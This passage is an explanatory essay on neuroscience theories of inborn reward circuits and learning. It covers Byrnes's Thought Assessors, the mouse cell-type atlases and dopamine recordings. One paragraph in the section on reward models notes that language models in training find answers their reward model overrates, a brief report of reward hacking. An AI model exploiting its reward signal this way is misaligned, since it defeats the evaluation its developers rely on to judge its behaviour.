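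| Dendritic errors | Voltage in the apical dendrite | Weakening the interneurons that cancel feedback creates false errors, and unwanted learning, when nothing unexpected has happened |
| Bursts | Fraction of firing events that are bursts | With the total rate of firing events held constant, more bursts strengthen a synapse and fewer weaken it |
| Prospective configuration | Shift in activity after the outcome | Before any synapse changes, activity moves to the pattern that the same cue will evoke after learning |
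| Temporal derivative | Change within the same neurons from prediction to outcome | The same two levels of activity strengthen a synapse when they rise and weaken it when they fall, and blocking layer 5 bursts to the pulvinar impairs predictive learning |

Unlike the other entries, the one for prospective configuration concerns the order of events. A cortex with error neurons or dendritic errors could also follow that order if outcomes influenced its activity strongly enough. An experiment could therefore confirm prospective configuration without showing which cells or compartments carry the error.

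## Theories in which inborn circuits train the cortex

A cortex that only learned to predict could forecast that a hot pan will burn a hand, but the forecast would not make the person let go. Motivation has to come from something else, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes that it comes from inborn circuits. He accepts that the cortex learns from prediction errors, but he doubts that avoiding surprise is a general motive, because people seek out novelty. He grants that they also dislike being confused.

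### One reward signal or many

In the simplest theory, dopamine neurons in the midbrain broadcast a single signal, a reward prediction error, and the rest of the brain learns to do whatever brings more reward. A single measure of reward is useful because an animal choosing between digging and swimming has to weigh food against the risk of injury.

But this account takes the reward as given. Evolution favours animals that survive and reproduce, but neither survival nor reproduction would work as a reward. As Marblestone points out in Asterisk, an animal that learned only from its failure to survive would die before it could learn anything. The brain needs earlier rewards for things like food, warmth and play, and these have to suit the species. Marblestone suggests that beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and that young squirrels pay special attention to acorns.

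For specific reactions, signals more informative than reward are sometimes available. If a golf ball hits someone in the face, a separate signal meaning "a flinch was due" would teach flinching much faster than a negative reward would. But when a mathematician's proof fails, nothing in the brain or the world indicates what the next line should have been, so trial and error guided by reward is the only option.

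These considerations favour the hypothesis of Marblestone, Wayne and Kording that the brain has many cost functions, which vary by region and age. When a driver brakes hard and narrowly avoids a crash, for example, the event as a whole is bad, but the circuit that moved the foot worked well. Byrnes has suggested that such a circuit could receive a local reward while the overall reward falls. As for age, curiosity probably matters most early in life. An infant knows too little to seek information for the sake of a plan, as an adult can, so it needs to find novelty rewarding in itself.

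A theory that allows many objectives lets a theorist invent a new one for every behaviour. To do more than list objectives, the theory has to explain how an inborn circuit could detect when to send each signal, which is surprisingly hard for social motives.

### Why the genome can't point to "friend"

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome can't hardwire a fear of death. An engineer who trains a network on photographs can't say beforehand which of its units will respond to trees. Similarly, a person learns the concept of death through experience, and its location in the brain isn't predictable, so the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and connects them to fear. Turner infers that a great many human values and biases can't be hardwired and must arise indirectly from things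 the genome can specify, such as learning rules and responses to simple sensations.

Turner's argument depends on the claim that addresses are unpredictable. On a coarse scale they are fairly predictable, since visual patterns end up in visual areas, and the region that responds most to faces is in roughly the same place in most people. Genes could guide a connection to that region. But nobody has found a comparable region for "friend" or "respected colleague", and even in the face region, experience helps determine what each neuron responds to. The argument is therefore convincing for abstract social concepts but less so for faces. It also does not rule out the indirect routes.

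Byrnes calls the same difficulty a symbol grounding problem, a term the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used for the question of how symbols connect to things in the world. Byrnes writes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the problem had stumped him since he took up neuroscience in 2019.

Ullman, Harari and Dorfman had already modelled one indirect route in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012), which Asterisk summarizes. Infants learn to recognize hands and to follow another person's gaze without anyone labelling either for them. The model starts with an inborn detector for "mover" events, in which one thing causes another to move. The mover is usually a hand, so the detector can label examples of hands for a learning system. An inborn face detector then draws attention to the eyes. On the assumption that people tend to look towards their hands, the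 system can use the position of each hand it finds to label the direction of a gaze. Following gaze then helps an infant attend to the same things as a parent.

The mover detector doesn't represent hands. Its output only has to be correct often enough to train a hand detector, which can then recognize hands that aren't moving anything. The model explains how an infant learns where someone is looking, but not why the infant cares. A theory of motives has to explain how information gets from learned concepts back to the circuits that produce rewards.

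### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem learns from scratch, meaning that its output is useless at birth and becomes useful through experience. He estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and amygdala (a structure involved in fear and other emotional reactions). The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains mostly inborn circuits for particular jobs and has its own access to the senses. For example, the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain, can detect an expanding dark shape overhead and make a mouse run without help from the visual cortex.

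The building block of the theory is what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor. It has many context inputs, which can come from almost anywhere in the brain, one output, and one supervisory signal that indicates what the output should have been. In the golf example, the supervisor fires when the ball hits. Inputs that were active about 0.3 seconds earlier, such as those responding to a shout of "Fore!", gain influence over the output, and the person starts to flinch at the shout. In its simplest form, the rule for each input is

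Δw ∝ (context input) × (supervisory signal 0.3 seconds later − output).

This circuit avoids Turner's problem because the genome doesn't have to specify which neurons will represent the shout. The genome supplies the supervisor and a broad set of inputs, and learning selects the informative ones.

Going upstairs for a sweater when cold requires predicting more than 0.3 seconds ahead. Byrnes extends the range by letting the steering subsystem switch between two sources for the supervisory signal. When an inborn circuit receives direct evidence, such as warmth on the skin, it overrides the prediction and supplies the correct value. Otherwise, the steering subsystem sends the predictor's current output back as the supervisory signal. The output on the stairs therefore becomes the target for the output a moment earlier, and with experience the predictor learns to anticipate the next override,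 however far off it is.

This is close to the learning rule behind the reward prediction error, except that the standard target is the reward plus the value of the new situation, while the target in Byrnes's circuit is one or the other. Suppose a stubbed toe hurts at a level of −1 per second, for either 20 or 40 seconds. Without discounting, the standard value at the start is −20 in the first case and −40 in the second, but Byrnes's circuit predicts −1 in both. He prefers his version because people hardly remember such a difference in duration. He also says the choice doesn't matter much to the larger theory.

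If learning moved backwards only 0.3 seconds per repetition, a 30-second walk upstairs to get a sweater would take 100 repetitions to learn. Byrnes proposes that the idea "I'm getting my sweater" stays active in the cortex throughout the walk, so once it predicts warmth at the end, it also predicts warmth at the beginning.

### Thought Assessors and valence

Byrnes proposes that the brain has hundreds or perhaps thousands of these predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each predicts a different signal in the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying, or release of the stress hormone cortisol. He places them mainly in the striatum and neighbouring structures, including parts of the amygdala, and suggests that particular dopamine neurons carry the supervisory signals back to them.

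One of the forecasts is valence, which indicates how good or bad the current thought is, all things considered. It has a special role in decisions, which proceed roughly as follows:

1. The cortex produces a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or an interpretation of what is happening. The senses limit the options, since a person can't simply decide to see a cat on an empty desk.
2. The Thought Assessors turn the activity that makes up this thought into a set of forecasts.
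3. The steering subsystem combines the forecasts with its own information about pain, hunger and so on. It triggers bodily reactions and settles the actual valence, either by accepting the forecast or by overriding it.
4. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can control behaviour. If it is low, the thought gives way to another.
5. The assessors learn from whatever signals the steering subsystem sent, and the cortex learns to produce thoughts with higher valence.

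The forecasts let inborn circuits respond to ideas they can't represent. For example, the hypothalamus has no concept of a restaurant, but it can respond to a forecast of food. Byrnes also uses the other forecasts to explain why valence can change before any new reward arrives, as when salt-deprived rats suddenly approach a cue for salt that they used to avoid.

Most of the supervisory signals in this theory train the assessors, which lie mainly outside the cortex, although Byrnes thinks some layer 5 neurons in the cortex do a similar job. The cortex learns from sensory prediction errors and from valence, and he thinks only part of it receives the main reward signal. The 2016 proposal by Marblestone and his colleagues instead allowed for special cost functions in many cortical areas. Evidence for a variety of inborn teaching signals could support either proposal, depending on where those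 signals go.

### Laughter, from tickling to office jokes

Laughter is one of Byrnes's most detailed examples. In *A Theory of Laughter*, last revised in 2024, he adopts the view that laughter evolved as a signal of play, like a dog's play bow. Play-fighting gives young animals practice for real fights, and the signal makes a play-fight less likely to turn into a real one. He guesses that an inborn rule makes a person laugh in company when circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem receive some evidence of danger and stronger evidence of safety.

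To see how this could lead from tickling to jokes, suppose that the circuits rate danger and safety from 0 to 1, and that laughter starts when danger is above 0.2 and safety is higher than danger. (The numbers are illustrative.) A father tickles his baby's neck. The unexpected touch on a vulnerable spot triggers part of the startle reaction and raises danger to 0.4, while his familiar voice and smell keep safety at 0.8. The baby laughs. If a stranger did the same, safety might be 0.1, and the baby would cry.

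Each episode also trains the assessors. The baby regularly sees wiggling fingers before the startle, so the assessors start to predict arousal when the fingers appear, and the baby laughs before they touch. Over the years, the assessors link arousal to more abstract things, such as embarrassment, broken taboos and threats to status. Other assessors link calm to the company of friends.

Thirty years later, the baby has grown up and is at lunch when a colleague mocks the boss. Nobody touches anyone, but remarks like this have led to trouble before, so the listener's brain forecasts arousal, which raises danger to 0.4. Only friends are at the table, so a forecast of calm puts safety at 0.7, and the same inborn rule that operated in the baby produces a laugh. If the boss were at the next table, danger might be 0.7 and safety 0.3, and nobody would laugh. Laughing is pleasant, so it raises the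 valence of the moment and makes the listener more inclined to have lunch with that colleague again. The inborn rule has therefore influenced the listener's choice of company, even though it contains no concept of a boss or a joke.

The account explains some puzzling facts. People can't tickle themselves, presumably because their own touch doesn't startle them. Most laughter in conversation doesn't follow jokes, either. Byrnes cites the psychologist Robert Provine, whose assistants judged only 10–20% of the comments just before a laugh to be even remotely humorous. But the theory defines danger very loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* lists superiority, relief and incongruity as the traditional explanations of laughter, and Byrnes's rule can cover at least superiority and incongruity by counting confusion and threats to status as mild danger. He predicts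 that readers will call his theory unfalsifiable when he explains away their counterexamples, and he calls the accusation "Totally fair".

Finding the circuit would help, but it is unclear whether anyone has. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that researchers have found these circuits in tickled rats. Byrnes writes that he can't identify the neurons and thinks nobody has studied them yet. Both could be right if the rat experiments found neurons that produce the laugh but not those that weigh danger against safety.

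Shame is harder to explain than laughter, which can begin with touch. Inborn circuits detect touch easily, but shame seems to depend on what another person thinks. In Marblestone's example, a scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of someone he admires, although his steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist or of admiration. Shame might begin with a parent's angry face and voice. An assessor could learn which patterns in the cortex precede the resulting distress, and those patterns could later overlap with the pattern for "someone important has noticed my mistake". Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sketches an answer to the general problem. Its abstract lists visual cues that the superior colliculus detects, learning in the amygdala, and brainstem control over attention and the rate of learning. Byrnes introduced the examples in an earlier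 essay, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, to illustrate the kind of algorithm to look for, and did not claim that they were complete or accurate.

### Reward models in language-model training

The developers of language models have a related problem. They want a network to be helpful or polite, and nobody can write a formula for either. Human raters can recognize a good answer, but they can't read the millions of answers that a network produces during reinforcement learning. So the scorer is often a reward model, a network that learns from a sample of their judgments. The raters compare pairs of answers, and if they prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model's loss is

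−log σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x),

where r_A and r_B are the scores it gives to the two answers. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the reward model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

A reward model and a Thought Assessor both learn to predict an evaluator's judgments, and both substitute for the evaluator when it lacks the information to judge. They differ in most other respects.

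| | Language-model training | Byrnes's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | People who understand the answers | Inborn circuits that don't represent the thought |
| Learned forecaster | Reward model | Thought Assessors |
| What the forecaster reads | The finished text | Activity inside the cortex, including unspoken thoughts |
| Forecasts | Usually one overall score | Hundreds or more, one of them valence |
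| Corrections from the judge | In rounds, or not at all once reinforcement learning starts | Throughout life |

The first difference is the most important. A reward model compresses judgments that people made with full use of their concepts, whereas a Thought Assessor has to connect concepts to inborn circuits that lack them. This is why Byrnes's theory needs so many kinds of supervision, while one is enough for a reward model. Some training methods also use a critic, a network that predicts the final score before the answer is complete, which is closer to forecasting valence on the way upstairs.

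A system that learns from a forecast can exploit the forecast's mistakes. Language models in training often find answers that the reward model overrates, and people can do something similar to their assessors. Byrnes gives the example of bringing on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. The forecast of crying is enough to cause them, even though nothing sad has happened. In his theory, overrides limit such tricks because the steering subsystem keeps checking the forecasts against hunger, pain and other signals that are hard to fake by imagining things.

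### How much is inborn?

In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Turner argue, roughly, that inborn rewards start the process but explain little about adult values. In their account, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came just before it. A toddler who gets juice becomes more likely to reach for juice, and as the child's model of the world improves, this tendency becomes a desire for juice itself, not for the reward it once produced. An adult's values are a collection of many such learned tendencies, so the inborn rewards can be few and crude. These tendencies can be traded off against each other, and can even lead the person to avoid experiences that would change them.

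A prisoner may go on hunger strike for political freedom. In Pope and Turner's account, a value learned long ago can outweigh the reward of eating. Byrnes warns against treating such a case as a contest between a learned self and inborn urges. He would say that the wish for freedom must also get its valence from somewhere, and he looks for the source in inborn social drives. Both accounts allow the prisoner to refuse food, so the hunger strike can't decide between them. Evidence on how closely social motives follow upbringing would help. If these motives are mostly learned from crude rewards, children raised in very different cultures should end up with very different basic social emotions. If inborn circuits specify them in detail, culture should change what triggers the emotions much more than the emotions themselves.

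According to another rival theory, behaviour can change without dopamine doing the teaching at that moment. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next, on many related tasks. At each step the network also received its previous action and the reward that followed. In one task it chose between two options with unknown chances of reward, which changed from one episode to the next. After training, the researchers froze the weights, but the network still tried both options in each new episode and settled on the better one. Slow changes in the weights had produced a second, faster learning process that ran entirely in the network's activity.

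Wang and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the cortex involved in planning, works in this way, with dopamine slowly training its connections over many tasks. An animal could then adapt within minutes without any synapse changing, and an experimenter looking for the learning signal in plasticity would miss it. Byrnes finds the framing unhelpful. He argues that any competent player of a video game acts on what it has seen earlier in the game, so by this standard much of reinforcement learning would count as learning to learn. His objection is more to the label than to the result. The proposal supplements the theory of inborn rewards more than it replaces it, because the slow training still needs a reward, which Wang and colleagues specified themselves.

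### What would refute the theory

Marblestone, who is sympathetic to Byrnes's ideas, concedes in Asterisk that they "are not fully biologically or algorithmically fleshed out". Without a better map of the brain, he writes, researchers testing them would not know quite where to look. He thinks a proper attempt would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Byrnes has said that he worked through his predictor circuit in his head and did not simulate it. He has also revised his claims about anatomy considerably since 2022, when by his own account he was confused about much of it. So far the theory is a plausible design. A useful first test would be to simulate a few inborn rules and see whether they lead to recognizable social motives.

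Byrnes's most specific prediction is that the amygdala contains dozens of small groups of neurons, each wired to a particular target in the steering subsystem. Each group would send its forecast to that target and receive a supervisory signal that comes, directly or indirectly, from much the same place. If all the groups received one common dopamine signal, whatever their targets, the idea of many separately trained assessors would be wrong. Blocking a single supervisory signal should also stop an animal from learning new triggers for one reaction, such as freezing, but not for others.

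An assessor can connect a learned concept to an inborn reaction only after the two have occurred close together, or after the concept has come to share features with one that was already connected. Another test is therefore whether animals reliably show an inborn reaction to something only the cortex can recognize the first time they meet it, with no relevant experience. If they did, the genome would be able to link inborn reactions to learned concepts directly, which would be evidence against both Turner's argument and Byrnes's solution. An inborn reaction to a snake's shape wouldn't count, because the superior colliculus might detect the shape without the cortex.

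## Anatomical evidence for an inborn reward function

Byrnes proposes that inborn circuits hold hundreds of separate rules for rewards and reactions. If so, the genome has to build each circuit, and neurons with different inborn jobs would probably use different sets of genes. A cortex that learns from scratch could consist of many copies of a few types of neuron. Anatomists can look for this difference by counting the types of neuron in each part of the brain, even without knowing what any circuit computes.

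### Two atlases of the mouse brain

Two teams published such counts for the whole mouse brain in December 2023. Both worked from RNA, which a cell makes when it uses a gene. All of a mouse's neurons carry the same genes but use different ones, so each cell's RNA provides a profile of that cell. Software sorts millions of these profiles into clusters by similarity, and each cluster is a candidate cell type.

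Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, profiled about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brain. Their program kept dividing clusters of nuclei until it could no longer find at least three genes that clearly separated the parts, which produced 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. The team then matched many of the clusters to positions in thin slices of a mouse brain. They measured each region's variety by counting the cell types needed to account for 95% of its mapped positions. The midbrain had the most variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which form the lower brainstem.

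In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sorted about 4.0 million cells into 5,322 clusters, 5,205 of them neuronal, and grouped the clusters into broader subclasses.

| Neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory: cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory: cortex, striatum and neighbouring structures | 52 | 1,051 |
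| Excitatory: thalamus and the adjoining habenula | 10 | 148 |
| Both kinds: hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin: midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory: midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

The second and fourth rows share some clusters. The last three rows, which consist mostly of hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, contain about 74% of neuronal clusters. Yao and colleagues profiled far more cells from the cortex and related structures than from the deep regions, so uneven sampling doesn't explain this high share. Their procedure also damaged many midbrain and hindbrain neurons, so the true variety there may be greater.

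Even a single patch of cortex contains many cell types. *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas* cites a count of about 100 cell populations in the mouse's primary motor cortex alone, and Yao and colleagues found more clusters in individual cortical areas than in many of the deep nuclei (compact groups of neurons). The cortex and the deep nuclei differ in how many cell types neighbouring regions share. If ten cortical areas all contained the same 100 types, while forty deep nuclei each had 20 types of their own, the cortex would have 100 types in total and the deep nuclei 800. Real cortical areas share their types less completely, but cortical types still tend to be widespread, while deep types are mostly local.

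### How variety grows with size

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, turn this pattern into an argument for Byrnes's two subsystems. They compare the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of types, and describe the relation as a power law,

T = c × N^b,

where T is the number of types, N the number of neurons and c a constant. In the learning regions (cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum) b is below 1, so types increase more slowly than neurons. In the steering regions (hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum, a structure next to the striatum) b is above 1, so types increase faster than neurons. Their text gives no values for b.

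Suppose one region has 100,000 neurons of 50 types, an average of 2,000 neurons per type, and another region has a hundred times as many neurons. If b is 0.2, the larger region has about 126 types, with an average of about 80,000 neurons each. If b is 1.2, it has about 12,600 types, with an average of only about 800 neurons each. Those 12,600 types are more than twice as many as either team found in the entire mouse brain, so a relation this steep could hold only over a limited range of sizes.

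Chen and Macosko's explanation is that extra neurons in the cortex add capacity to a general learning algorithm, much as extra weights do in an artificial network, while extra neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem add circuits for particular problems. The preprint compares these circuits to the code in tax software, which has to handle every exception separately. A chess program's reward function can be a single rule (+1 for checkmating, −1 for being checkmated), but they think an animal's has to cover pain, thirst, nausea, loneliness and much else.

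The argument does not require an exponent above 1. In the earlier example, adding more cortical areas would leave the number of types unchanged (b = 0), while adding more deep nuclei of the same size would increase types and neurons in proportion (b = 1). That difference is enough to distinguish copying from specialization. For b to exceed 1, larger regions would also need fewer neurons per type than smaller ones, and whether the data show this may depend on where anatomists draw the borders.

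Some regions also fit the division poorly. Chen and Macosko list the thalamus among the deep structures with great diversity, but Yao and colleagues found relatively few types there. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem, yet part of it contains neurons so similar to hypothalamic ones that Yao and colleagues grouped them together. Byrnes could reply that his theory predicts many separate groups of neurons in the amygdala, but if learning regions can be diverse too, diversity doesn't identify a region as inborn.

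The preprint isn't independent support for Byrnes either. Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. Chen and Macosko also both worked on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues. The distribution of types is better supported than this interpretation of it, because Yao and colleagues found much the same distribution in a separate dataset and with a different explanation in mind.

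### Wiring in flies and mice

Neurons in the deep regions can train the learning regions only if they can send signals to them. The fruit fly offers a clear example of such signals because biologists have a full wiring map of its brain. Flies learn associations, such as between a smell and food, in a structure called the mushroom body. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that the fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to combinations of the fly's internal state and, to some extent, external cues. Each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body.

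Separate compartments could let an animal learn several things about one event. Suppose a fly encounters a smell that sometimes comes with sugar and sometimes with an electric shock. If a single dopamine signal trained the whole structure, the good and bad outcomes would partly cancel, and the fly would learn that the smell is roughly neutral. With separate signals, the fly could learn in one compartment that the smell predicts food and in another that it predicts danger. A hungry fly could then weigh the two predictions differently from a well-fed one.

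The mushroom body is the best anatomical evidence that a brain can use many teaching signals at once. But the 20 kinds of neuron may not serve 20 different objectives, since several could carry versions of the same reward prediction error. The mushroom body is also not a cortex. Its compartments look more like the Thought Assessors that Byrnes places mainly in the striatum, so they don't show that cortical areas receive separate signals.

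Studies in mice have identified circuits that might produce rewards. Marblestone describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified hypothalamic circuits involved in the response to social isolation. A mouse kept alone enters an unpleasant state resembling loneliness, seeks company, and interacts more than usual when it is back with other mice. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of hypothalamic neurons that combine the animal's drive state with social contact to control mating. Inborn circuits evidently deal with social needs as well as food and temperature.

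These circuits explain why a mouse wants company, but they would be part of a reward function only if the relief of loneliness also acted as a learning signal, changing synapses elsewhere so that the mouse learns, for example, which tunnel leads to its companions. The circuits also don't explain how the genome could attach a reward to a learned concept such as "friend", because a mouse can recognize company by touch and smell.

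### Other explanations for the variety

Much of the variety in the deep brain probably has nothing to do with reward. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing. A circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the head in the right order, while tracking breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. This takes specialized inborn neurons, but they don't need to send the cortex a learning signal. The same is true of the neurons that control breathing and hormone release. The retina also has dozens of cell types in precise circuits, but it processes images rather than computing reward.

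Yao and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require rewards. They suggest that the lower part of the brain mainly handles survival, including feeding, reproduction and metabolism, and has dedicated cells and circuits for these functions. They suggest that the upper part, including the cortex, handles adaptation to circumstances. Their hypothesis and Byrnes's theory both predict many specialized neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

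But bodily control can't be the whole explanation. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells made rodents thirsty or nauseous, and a report that electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus caused shame in a human patient. Some cells both regulate the body and supply motives. For example, activating one population in the mouse's ventromedial hypothalamus raises blood glucose and promotes panic-like behaviour. So researchers may not be able to divide the cell types neatly into two groups.

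Byrnes's theory would need only a small share of these clusters. The last three rows of the table contain 3,875. If only 5% of them helped to produce rewards and other teaching signals, that would be about 190, close to the hundreds of signals he proposes. At 50% it would be more than 1,900. The atlases give the theory some support, because finding that the deep regions were as repetitive as the cerebellum could have counted against it. But they support the survival hypothesis just as well, and they can't show what share of the clusters helps to produce teaching signals.

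### How far the counts depend on method

The number of types depends heavily on how finely researchers divide them. The review *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* lists another atlas of the whole mouse brain with only 308 clusters. Herb, Glover and colleagues reported 108 robust neuron subtypes in the human hypothalamus in *Single-cell genomics reveals region-specific developmental trajectories underlying neuronal diversity*. A Columbia University news item on the same dataset of 241,096 cells, *Researchers at Columbia’s Naomi Berrie Diabetes Center Illuminate the Complexity*, gives a figure of up to 369.

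The two large mouse atlases agree closely on the total number of cell clusters but not on the number in particular groups. Langlieb and colleagues count 13 clusters of dopamine neurons in the whole brain, whereas Yao and colleagues count 39 in one midbrain group alone. Neither number is much help in working out how many separate dopamine signals a mouse could have.

A cluster may also be a temporary state of a cell. Langlieb and colleagues say researchers will need samples from different times of day, and from animals facing different challenges, to learn which clusters are fixed during development and which can change in adulthood. Yao and colleagues included cells collected during the mice's dark phase and found that the time of day had little effect on their classification. They still caution that some clusters may not be true cell types.

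The regional pattern depends less on how finely cells are classified than the totals do. If one counts the 315 neuronal subclasses instead of the clusters, the last three rows of the table still hold 74%. At the coarsest level, they hold 16 of the 29 neuronal classes, or 55%. Their share falls because, as Yao and colleagues noticed, clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble each other more than clusters in the cortex do. The deep brain therefore has many similar cell types, while the cortex has fewer, more distinct ones. Many small inborn circuits built from related parts would produce this pattern, but so could a clustering method that splits similar cells too readily.

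The cortex also varies by region. Langlieb and colleagues found that its inhibitory neurons are closely related to cells in many other structures, whereas its excitatory projection neurons, which send signals over long distances, are more specialized by region. Chen and Macosko treat regional differences within the cortex as adjustments to a common learning algorithm. The differences could also help particular areas optimize particular objectives, as Marblestone and colleagues proposed in 2016. Even two areas with identical cells could learn different things if they received different teaching signals, so a uniform cortex would not imply a single objective.

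### Connectomes and comparisons between species

A connectome, a map of all the connections between neurons, would show where each type of deep neuron sends its signals. Neurons that connect only to muscles or hormone-releasing cells probably control the body. Neurons that reach the dopamine system, the striatum or the cortex could supply teaching signals. A mouse connectome could also test Byrnes's prediction about the amygdala's wiring.

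A connectome would still leave out signalling by neuropeptides, small molecules that can spread beyond the synapse. Langlieb and colleagues found that about 81% of their cell types make at least one neuropeptide and about 92% have receptors for more than three. Researchers would need to combine the wiring map with maps of these molecules, and record from the cells to find out when they are active.

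Comparing species could help show which of the two explanations of the deep brain's variety is right, because they imply different evolutionary histories. Chen and Macosko think evolution keeps adding new cell types to the steering regions, while the number of types in learning regions stays much the same. Yao and colleagues suspect that cell types in the lower brain have changed little, while those in the upper brain have diversified faster.

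The results so far suggest that new cell types are not the main source of differences between species. Zimmer (2023) reports that researchers who compared human brains with those of chimpanzees and gorillas found a match for every human cell type, but a few hundred genes were more or less active in humans. Columbia's researchers found that hypothalamic cell types are largely the same in mice and humans, although the gene networks that control them differ. *Study Sheds Light on Development and Evolution of the Human Hypothalamus* (AZoLifeSciences, 2025) describes a comparison of mammals that points to changes in the proportions of neurons, their locations and their sensitivity to input. Evolution may therefore change motives more often by altering existing cells than by adding new types, and a count of types would miss those changes.

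The most informative comparison would be between closely related species with different motives. Prairie voles, for example, form lasting pairs, while meadow voles generally don't. If inborn reward circuits explain this difference, the two species should differ in the numbers, connections or receptors of particular neurons deep in the brain, even when raised in the same conditions. If the deep circuits matched in all three, the difference would more likely come from how the two species learn.

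## Recordings of error and reward signals in living brains

A wiring map can show that one group of neurons reaches another, but not when or why those neurons fire. To find out, researchers record neural activity while animals learn. They use a model of the task to compute how large the error or expected reward should be at each moment, then check whether the activity of some neurons follows the computed value.

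If neurons' activity correlates with the prediction error computed from a model, the neurons carry information about that error, but synapses may not use the information to change. An unexpected drop of juice makes a thirsty monkey more alert and makes it lick, so many neurons that have nothing to do with learning will also be more active when the prediction error is large. The computed error also depends on the choice of model, because nobody can observe an animal's expectation directly. A recording is therefore most useful when two theories predict changes in opposite directions.

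### Dopamine and reward prediction errors

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons with the reward prediction error of reinforcement learning. Before a monkey had learned the task, the neurons fired a burst when juice arrived. Once a light or sound reliably came before the juice, the burst moved to that cue, and the juice had little effect. When the experimenters withheld expected juice, firing dipped at about the moment the juice was due. These changes match the earlier worked example of the light and the juice. The dip is the most telling because nothing happens in the outside world at that moment, so the neurons could only be responding to a timed expectation.

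Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues found in 2020 that mouse dopamine neurons differ systematically from each other, whereas the classic theory treats dopamine as one number that all the neurons share. In recordings from mice that received rewards of unpredictable size, some neurons responded to a medium-sized reward as if it were better than expected, and others as if it were worse.

The proposed explanation is that dopamine neurons differ in how they weight good and bad surprises. Suppose a mouse gets either 1 or 9 drops of juice, with equal probability. A neuron that weights both kinds of surprise equally settles at an expectation of 5, the average. If it weights good surprises three times as heavily, it settles at 7, where 3 × (9 − 7) equals 7 − 1. With the weights reversed, it settles at 3. A reward of 6 would then produce a burst in the neuron that expects 3 and a dip in the one that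 expects 7. Together, such neurons represent the range of likely rewards. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Dopamine neurons therefore signal many numbers, but all of them are about reward, and none is a correction specific to an individual neuron in visual cortex.

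Dopamine neurons can also respond to success that brings no food or drink. In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches. About half the times a bird sang a particular syllable, they played a noise over it, so that it sounded to the bird like a mistake. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more after an undistorted one. An undistorted syllable was better than expected because the bird had often heard it go wrong, so the result fits a prediction error and not just a detector of mistakes. *Correctness is its own reward* points out that the bird has to work out this reward for itself. The recordings don't show where in the brain it does so.

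### Looking forward from cues or backward from rewards

In 2022, Jeong and colleagues challenged the standard interpretation of dopamine. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, and argued that it tracks the likely causes of reward, which mice learn by looking backward. For example, an animal that looks backward after getting juice learns whether a tone tends to come before it, rather than how likely juice is after a tone.

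To count as a cause, the tone has to be more common before rewards than at other times. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the calculation, which in plain notation is

contingency = M(at rewards) − M(overall),

where M is the average strength of the memory trace that the tone has left. If the trace averages 0.9 when rewards arrive and 0.1 overall, the contingency is 0.8, and the tone looks like a cause. If the tone sounds so often that the overall average is 0.85, the contingency is only 0.05.

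Both accounts predict that a tone will come to evoke dopamine once it reliably comes before juice, so the basic 1997 pattern doesn't distinguish between them. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, looked at how fast the response develops. They trained thirsty mice to associate a brief tone with sugar water. The gap between one reward and the next tone was one minute for 19 mice and ten minutes for another 19. The first group took an average of 94 pairings to start licking in response to the tone, and the second took 8.8. The team measured dopamine in five mice from the first group and seven from the second, and responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 pairings, respectively. The second group needed about a tenth as many pairings, so both groups took about the same total time to learn.

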